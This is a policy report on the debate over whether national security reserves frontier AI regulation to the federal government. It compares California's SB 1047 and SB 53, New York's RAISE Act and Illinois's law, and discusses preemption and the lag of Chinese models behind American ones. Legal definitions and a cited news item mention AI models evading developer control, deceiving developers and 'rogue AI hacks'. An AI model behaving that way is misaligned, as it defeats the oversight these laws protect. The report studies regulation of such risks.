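# Does national security put frontier AI beyond the reach of state law?

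## Which laws and which federal powers are in dispute?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws about the most serious harms these models could cause. These laws, called the state frontier AI laws in this report, are in force or about to take effect. In 2024, California nearly adopted a much stricter law, SB 1047. Its opponents argued, among other things, that frontier models are so closely tied to export controls, military rivalry with China and intelligence work that only the federal government should regulate them. Critics can now make the same argument against the state frontier AI laws.

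### Frontier models, weights and dual use

A company, called the developer, trains a frontier model by using computers to process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement or safeguards. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the developer cannot retrieve it.

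The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The total includes later training that refines an existing model. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. This measure will become outdated, so the act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year.

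Officials call these models dual-use because the same abilities serve civilian and military ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers fix them but also helps intruders exploit them. Knowledge of biology and chemistry that speeds up drug research could also help someone make a weapon. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use a commercial model to translate documents, sift intercepted messages or write code. The risk of cyberattacks has recently caused the most alarm in Washington. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis of federal AI legislation, the Trump administration's attitude changed markedly in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

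State lawmakers are concerned about the same dangers. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mention biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities". A reader could take that passage as a reason for the state to act or as an admission that the subject belongs to the federal government.

### From SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

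SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and to some costly adaptations of them. Before training began, developers would have had to put protections against intruders in place, ensure they could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from certain weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, at least $500 million of damage from such cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm.

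According to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill would have let the Attorney General sue for damages and court orders. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

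SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, kept little of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a policy think tank, lists the main provisions that were dropped: the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits and the penalties tied to computing cost. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. A "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The company, not the state, sets the safety standard in that framework, but the law requires the company to follow it.

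Catastrophic risk has a precise meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
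- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation. The Attorney General can seek the act's main penalty, up to $1 million per violation, only from large developers.

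The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its own developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have counted a theft of weights that hurt nobody if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The difference has already mattered. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the gap a mistake.

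New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047, and descriptions of it from 2025 are now out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

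New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file that names its owners and contacts. An office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, runs the scheme and may write further rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still showed that date when the site checked the code in November. The office has opened registration, and on 17 November the state Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

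Illinois enacted the third of these laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise copies much of California's wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and the audits become compulsory only a year later. Incident reports go to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which is also its homeland security office.

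| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; some adaptations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
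| Fullest duties fall on | All developers of such models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | As SB 53, plus disclosure statement | As SB 53, plus disclosure statement |
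| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Main penalty (Attorney General sues) | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training computation cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

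All three enacted laws would allow a federal system, which does not yet exist, to replace some or all of their requirements. State officials in California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer may then follow the federal standard instead. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal scheme in place of its whole act, but only if that scheme also required independent audits.

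California may soon go beyond requiring disclosure. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not law, but they would restore much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024 and add to it. Newsom also recently signed two bills on auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

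### The federal bodies

Four federal agencies matter most to the dispute.

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls, the rules that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.
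- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, pipelines and similar systems to defend themselves against attack.

None of the four runs a general licensing system for frontier models, but the federal government does have power over them. A 2026 executive order put the NSA in charge of a voluntary programme that tests models for offensive cyber abilities before release. In June, as Bullock recounts, the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether, and no state frontier AI law contains a comparable power.

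### State authority and preemption

A state can regulate dangers without permission from Congress because it has a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people within its borders. Building codes, medical licences and quarantine orders all rest on this authority. Congress has no such general authority and can legislate only under the powers the Constitution grants it, though these are broad and include powers over interstate and foreign commerce and national defence. The state frontier AI laws are ordinary safety laws in that they aim to prevent deaths, injuries and property damage, but the product they regulate is unusual because the armed forces and foreign governments also want it.

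Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance where nobody could obey both laws or where federal regulation covers a field so completely that it leaves no room for state rules. In a few cases, the Supreme Court has set aside state laws for intruding on foreign relations. SB 53 includes a clause making it inapplicable where federal law preempts it. The New York and Illinois acts have no such clause, but this makes little difference because the Supremacy Clause binds every state regardless.

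### May states regulate, and are they fit to?

The claim that national security puts frontier AI beyond the states can mean that states have no legal authority to regulate it, or that they would regulate it badly. People often assert both together. Bullock, for example, writes that the federal government is, "constitutionally and practically speaking", the only body that can realistically be trusted with complex, high-stakes national security projects. The two claims need separate arguments, because states' legal authority depends on the Constitution, what Congress has enacted and the text of the state laws, while their competence depends on expertise, money, access to secret information and the ability to supervise companies based elsewhere.

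Bullock thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run a demanding audit programme, and he observes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, satisfies California's SB 53 with a cursory safety framework that the state has no realistic way to improve. He still opposes a draft federal bill because it would preempt state laws too broadly. The xAI example is weaker evidence about state competence than it looks, because California's legislature chose a light-touch law and a better-staffed agency would have had no more power under it. Bullock doesn't present the federal government as ready either. In his account, events apparently caught it by surprise, and the Fable 5 order was a hurried response that relied on powers that weren't designed for AI.

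Different institutions also decide the two questions. A judge cannot strike down the Illinois act on the ground that Illinois has too few engineers. Congress can consider such a shortage, and within its constitutional powers it may displace a valid state law simply because it thinks a federal agency would do better.

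## Why do some say national security leaves no room for state rules?

The national-security argument against SB 1047 developed in the summer of 2024. In a letter of 21 August to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, OpenAI (2024) wrote that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" because of AI's implications for national security and American competitiveness. Two months earlier, Dean Ball, then a technology policy researcher, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, had reached much the same conclusion in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, made a constitutional argument a year later. He told a House subcommittee that the Constitution already reserves the regulation of frontier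 models to the national government (Frazier, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*).

All of them would leave the states some role, and the dispute is about the development of the models themselves. OpenAI suggested state laws on biased hiring and deepfakes, Ball and Rozenshtein would let states decide whether employers may use AI in job searches, and Frazier would let states police deceptive practices.

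They also ask for different remedies. Ball and Rozenshtein want Congress to pass a preemption law, which implies that states may regulate until Congress stops them. OpenAI asked a legislator to drop a bill but did not claim in its letter that the bill was unconstitutional. Only Frazier argues that states already lack the power to regulate.

The argument rests on five premises, which support different conclusions.

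| Premise | Claim | What it would establish if true |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Weapons and similar threats are federal business | States may not act, but only if federal power over the subject is exclusive |
| Expertise | Federal agencies have more knowledge and staff | States would act less well |
| Secrecy | State officials cannot see the relevant intelligence | States would act less well |
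| Competition with China | State rules slow American developers | States would act less well, unless a rule conflicts with federal law or foreign policy |
| One national voice | No single state should decide for the country | Congress should decide; states may not act only if a constitutional limit on their reach applies |

### Weapons as a federal subject

SB 1047 would have required developers to plan against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, with oversight from the state Attorney General and a new board. OpenAI objected that the federal government manages such risks best. Even if it does, a state could still have the right to legislate on them.

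Frazier begins with the Articles of Confederation, the looser union that preceded the Constitution, under which states pursued conflicting policies on trade and money. In his reading, the founders responded by making the federal government alone responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability. He adds that federal inaction on such a matter does not give states the authority to step in. He argues that frontier AI is one of these matters because it has made biological weapons easier to create while defences have lagged, and he cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who concluded that the technical safeguards rest on unfounded assumptions. He concludes that frontier models fall "squarely and exclusively" under national authority.

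Few people would deny that an engineered pathogen is a national danger, but the word "exclusively" is harder to justify. To support it, Frazier cites the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that urged ratification of the Constitution, and some legal scholarship, but no court decision barring states from a subject because it touches national security. A pathogen released in Los Angeles would also kill Californians, and preventing deaths within a state's borders is the core of its police power.

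Federal and state authority often overlap. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) gives the example of airport noise, which affects both interstate travel and the health of people living near the runway. Courts, Congress, federal agencies and local governments worked out the division of authority over decades, in response to jet engines and larger airports. Bullock accepts that the federal case is usually strongest on interstate commerce and national security, but he denies that anyone can draw the final boundary while a technology is new.

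Frazier's rule also means that if Congress does nothing, nobody may regulate a danger that he himself says is outpacing the defences against it. He urges Congress to act, but his rule would still exclude the states whether it did or not.

### Expertise and secret intelligence

The expertise premise is more modest and easier to support. OpenAI wrote that federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the US AI Safety Institute (the predecessor of CAISI) have the knowledge and resources to handle a crisis and its international effects. It also argued that experts are so scarce that states hiring them would weaken the federal agencies, so even a competent state regulator could do harm.

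The letter gives no estimate of how many specialists a state would take, and the number depends on the law. SB 53 leaves safety standards to the developers, so California needs few experts to run it. The mandatory standards and testing that Newsom's administration proposed in November 2026 would require many more, which would make OpenAI's objection stronger.

Ball and Rozenshtein raised the same doubt, asking how California, with a $60 billion budget deficit and government pay scales, could staff an agency to oversee some of the most complex technology ever built. They were criticizing an early version of SB 1047, which would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department and required developers to give assurances under oath. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a blogger's close reading of the bill, amendments in August 2024 removed the division and the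 penalty of perjury. They left a nine-member board to write rules for auditors and issue guidance that developers didn't have to follow. The staffing objection therefore applies less to the bill Newsom vetoed than to the early version.

They pose the secrecy premise as a question in their article, asking how state legislators without classified intelligence can weigh safety rules against the risk of hobbling a geopolitically important industry. This is a fair point about setting the overall balance. A legislature without secret briefings could misjudge how close a foreign rival is, or how far a hostile government has got in misusing AI. But it could still know enough to require a company to publish a safety plan. Whether a regulator needs secrets to enforce a law is a separate question that depends on the duties in that law.

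The Constitution also does not require lawmakers to have access to intelligence before they legislate. Ball and Rozenshtein themselves would have technical standards set by agencies like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which they chose for its technical expertise. NIST is a civilian standards body, so much of the knowledge they want regulators to have is presumably not secret.

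### Competition with China

OpenAI argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries such as China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener on 2 August that SB 1047 would weaken the country's position as the world's technology leader. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity (2026), an advocacy group, joined some forty other organizations in telling Congress that fragmented state regulation "threatens both our national security and our economic competitiveness". The security threat they describe is largely economic, because they expect companies burdened by many sets of rules to fall behind foreign competitors. They identify no weapon, secret or military programme that state laws endanger.

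That is a reason to worry about burdensome rules, whoever writes them. If a compulsory safety test delays a model by a month, a Chinese competitor gains a month whether California or Congress required the test. The problem specific to states is that several may impose inconsistent requirements. Congress could solve this by preempting state rules, but states can also reduce it by copying one another, as New York and Illinois largely did with California's law. These letters give no evidence of how much the existing laws slow anyone down.

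The national security argument ties more specifically to federal policy when it concerns open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. A state law that holds developers liable for misuse may discourage them from publishing weights. If it did, it would affect which American models foreign companies and armed forces can obtain, which export controls also address. OpenAI concluded that federal authorities should decide the balance between open and closed models.

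Ball and Rozenshtein also want the federal government to decide, but their aim is to protect open release. Their three proposals for preempting state law would forbid states to obstruct the distribution of open-weight models, reserve mandatory technical standards to federal agencies, and limit liability by presuming, unless someone proves otherwise, that users are responsible for what they do with a model. OpenAI's letter did not commit itself to open release, so people who agree that Washington should decide about open models may still disagree about what it should decide.

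A state law is not invalid merely because it overlaps with export controls. A court would still need a ground for preemption, and that ground would normally invalidate a particular duty rather than exclude states from the whole subject.

### One voice for the country

Some argue that the country needs a single voice, both abroad and at home. On the foreign side, OpenAI pointed out that the Biden administration had joined international statements on AI safety, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. In CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), an industry coalition similarly urged California to follow federal guidance on issues that cross national borders. In its letter, OpenAI did not name any international commitment that SB 1047 would have broken. A state law that requires companies to test for catastrophic risk would seem to support agreements on AI safety more than undermine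 them.

Ball and Rozenshtein think the most fundamental problem with state regulation is domestic. How much catastrophic risk to accept in exchange for faster progress is partly a value judgment, and Americans disagree about it. Most of the leading developers are in California, so its legislature could make that judgment for people who have no vote there. Ball and Rozenshtein are more optimistic than those who fear catastrophe but don't claim that those people are wrong. They compare AI models to electrical outlets and mobile phones, for which the country has common technical standards.

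They also suggest that Congress may have deliberately left model safety unregulated. In 2024 a Senate working group recommended spending $32 billion on AI research but only asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before release. Neither major presidential candidate was campaigning for model safety rules. This is weak evidence that the country decided to leave models unregulated, and an even weaker reason to stop states from regulating them. In 2025, as Bullock recounts, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

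Frazier objects on constitutional grounds. He argues that states are equal and that each state's authority ends at its border, so a large state may not use its market to govern people elsewhere who never consented to its laws. The obvious difficulty is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in certain conditions, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. Frazier replies that California's rule did not force those farmers to change all their production or alter the product itself, since "a pig is a pig". A developer, by contrast, cannot afford fifty training runs, each lasting months, to satisfy fifty legislatures. If one state dictates how a model is trained, people in every other state get a model trained to that state's requirements.

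This would be a serious objection to a law that prescribed training methods or kept a model off the market. It applies poorly to the state frontier AI laws, because a developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country without retraining anything. The argument also has little to do with national security, since it would apply equally to a video game if the studio could afford to make only one version and a state demanded changes to it.

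Congress has often found such concerns persuasive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the history of preemption for emerging technologies and found three main motives: preventing a fragmented national industry, restraining states that would impose their preferences on everyone else, and drawing on federal expertise, especially on national security. These motives closely match Ball and Rozenshtein's case, but they do not show that states had no power before Congress acted. They were Congress's reasons for passing laws to displace state rules, and it seldom did so without providing a federal replacement.

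### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, arguing that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress to pass one. He told the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". Wiener has since called it "absurd" for Washington to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

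This is a good answer to anyone who says states should wait. But it does not show that state agencies have the necessary expertise, and it would not satisfy Frazier, who thinks federal silence gives the states no authority.

Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, which is slightly unfair because OpenAI had objected to the provisions giving enforcement to the Attorney General and oversight to a state board. But it did not dispute the central duties, which were to test the most powerful models for foreseeable dangers and to be able to shut them down. As Wiener noted, OpenAI had repeatedly committed itself to safety evaluations.

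His most direct reply to the security argument was that thorough testing for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security". "Only" is too strong, since a badly designed test could waste scarce experts' time or expose dangerous information. But the reply does point to a gap in OpenAI's case. If a risk matters to national security, that is a reason to reduce it, and a state law that helps reduce it serves the same purpose as federal policy. An opponent has to explain what the state's involvement would damage, as OpenAI tries to do with its claim about scarce talent.

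Wiener named two former defence officials as supporters. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Andrew Weber had been Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, a post that covered most of the weapons OpenAI wanted to leave to federal agencies. Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* names Weber as a supporter but quotes only Shanahan, who said the bill addressed the most dangerous near-term risks to society and national security "at the state level" and in practical ways. He said it picked up where President Biden's executive order on AI left off and laid groundwork for discussion between the industry and federal, state and local governments.

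Shanahan's words are evidence that not all security professionals see this as a purely federal matter. He evidently thought that a state law could add to federal work. He did not discuss whether California could recruit enough specialists or manage without classified information, and a general's endorsement does not determine what the Constitution allows.

### Lofgren's different objection

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who was the senior minority member of the House Science Committee, opposed the bill on different grounds from the supporters of federal control who sometimes count her as an ally. OpenAI cited her opposition in its letter. In her own letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill relied on standards and evaluations that did not yet exist.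 She also objected that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting demonstrated harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

Lofgren also feared that the bill would hurt innovation. She argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for other people's misuse, and that entrepreneurs would not build on a model that its developer could switch off. She also thought some companies might leave California or withhold their models from the state. She did support the bill's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for public computing research.

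Nearly all of the objections in Lofgren's letter would apply equally to a federal law with the same contents, because the science would be just as immature if Congress legislated first. The letter does not argue that states lack competence in national security. After the veto, she did say in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue "should be handled at the federal level", but she did not base that remark on security.

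### How positions have moved

OpenAI's approach had changed by August 2025, when California was considering SB 53. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) proposed that the state treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. The company still warned that a patchwork of state laws would help Chinese competitors, who would not obey those laws, but it now accepted that California might have requirements.

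If the security of frontier models were so sensitive that only federal agencies could oversee it, a European code would be a strange substitute. The proposal to accept one makes more sense as an attempt to avoid duplicate paperwork. SB 53 adopted the idea only for incident reports.

Ball's position also shifted, towards a national rule for frontier developers and limits on some of the local rules he had earlier been willing to tolerate. In 2024 he helped draft a federal bill against state laws like SB 1047, which a co-author announced in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. The following year, Ball (2025) drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which combined federal transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Bullock describes the federal duties as slightly stronger than those in existing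 state transparency laws. In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Several of these categories concern uses of AI, which Ball and Rozenshtein had largely wanted to leave to the states.

Supporters of preemption disagree about how far it should go. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) believes constitutional law firmly supports federal oversight, but would leave broad preemption to Congress alone. It also reports that Anthropic wants any preemption read narrowly, with doubts resolved in the states' favour.

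Bullock's July 2026 analysis is now the most developed version of the capacity argument. It starts from the possibility that AI will have extremely serious security implications within ten years, perhaps within two. Serious regulation might then become necessary, and he thinks only the federal government could carry it out. Because an agency cannot acquire expertise in a few months, he argues, Congress should start building one now.

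Illinois's audit requirement illustrates his concern. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. The act gives no agency express power to write detailed rules to prevent this. A federal regulator could license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and revoke the licences of those who didn't meet them.

Yet he thinks broad preemption would be a mistake, because states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress blocked state laws and then failed to update its own, the country could be left with rules designed for the models of 2026. State laws have also been useful to federal drafters. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. *AI Federalism* had already recommended preempting only narrow, well-understood categories of state law,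 and only to the extent that federal rules replace them.

In a reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that the draft's preemption is already narrow because it would cover the development of AI models, which only a few companies do, and would spare most laws about the far more numerous products built with them. Both sides expect it to displace state frontier AI laws, among others. Bullock would accept that loss if Congress enacted equally strong federal rules and left other state AI laws alone.

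## Do state safety rules weaken the United States against China?

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that state rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. For that to happen, a state law must take up enough of developers' money or time to slow the leading companies. The slowdown must then shrink their lead over Chinese rivals, and the smaller lead must leave the armed forces or intelligence agencies worse off. Each step needs its own evidence, and some have very little.

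### The cost of complying with SB 53

SB 53 mostly requires large developers to produce documents. A developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also submit summaries of internal risks, by default every three months, and run an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns.

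None of these duties requires a waiting period or a state official's approval. A developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, the report can be a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

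The official cost figures cover only the state's own spending. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the state Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on consultants and eight staff to review reports, investigate and enforce the law. Those figures were for an earlier, stricter version of the bill, with compulsory audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated them for the final text, although legislators had by then dropped the audits and moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. Neither analysis estimates the cost to developers, which is needed to assess whether the rules weaken the United States against China.

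If a developer needed a compliance team as expensive as the one the Department of Justice wanted, at $2 million a year, the team would cost less than 0.4 percent of revenue for any company with the full duties, which start at $500 million in revenue. The bill's sponsors said that such companies spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training. Even a team ten times as expensive would add only 2 percent to a training budget of $1 billion. The comparison is crude, because a developer's scarcest resource may be the time of the few people who understand a new model. Still, compliance would have to cost far more than $2 million a year before the expense alone slowed a frontier developer.

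Companies were also doing much of the work before the law existed. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The sponsor had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic, which has to comply, also supported the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that developers typically published model cards at release, though the level of detail varied widely. The law therefore adds the least work for companies that already disclosed a lot.

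Once a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty, lawyers will check each statement, because a materially false one can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises a month of testing before release can no longer quietly skip it, so the law could in effect enforce a month's delay. But the developer wrote the promise itself and may revise it if it publishes its reasons.

### Why SB 1047 was different

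The cost argument was stronger against SB 1047, because its duties before training and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could have delayed a model. Developers could not have been sure how a court would interpret "unreasonable", and cautious lawyers might have advised waiting for more tests. The penalties would also have been larger. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation that caused harm and $300 million for a later one.

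In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to very expensive models. That is a good reason to think the companies could have afforded to comply, but it doesn't show how long the requirements would have delayed a model, since testing can take months however rich the company is. Nobody could measure the delay because the bill was vetoed. The question of delay will return if California adopts the mandatory standards and testing that Newsom's administration proposed in November 2026.

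### One state or fifty

Complying with fifty states' paperwork could be expensive even if complying with one state's is cheap. If every state wrote its own definitions, deadlines and forms, and each required a separate $2 million team, a developer would spend $100 million a year, a fifth of the revenue of a company just over SB 53's threshold. Conflicting substantive rules would be worse. A developer that wanted a single national release date would have to wait for the slowest state, and two states might demand incompatible safeguards. Developers would also have to prepare for bills that might never pass. Americans for Prosperity and its allies told Congress that states had introduced hundreds of AI bills.

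The frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a company can use one safety framework, with small additions, for all three. The reporting deadlines differ, but a company can meet the shortest one everywhere. California's law, SB 53, also stops the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

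When states copy each other's laws, they keep down the cost of complying with each additional one, but Illinois copied most of a law and still added an expensive yearly audit. The next state may not copy at all. The patchwork argument is therefore better as a warning about future laws than as a description of the present ones. Its supporters also concede that large firms may absorb the costs, and they worry most about start-ups. But most of the duties in these three laws don't apply to a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, and none apply to one that trains no frontier model.

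### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually express the American lead as the number of months since the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Epoch AI, a research group, measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into one scale. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

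CAISI uses a method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. It then finds the values that best fit all the results. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

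DeepSeek's own figures showed a smaller gap. CAISI read them as putting V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a software test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen.

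Then in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On one set of tests, K3 trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 scores 158 on the index, slightly behind the 163 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a think tank on technology and security. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the five-point gap represents about four months of progress.

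Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found the gap narrowing, as NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports.

| Source of estimate | Chinese models | Lag behind the American or closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, reported by the Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
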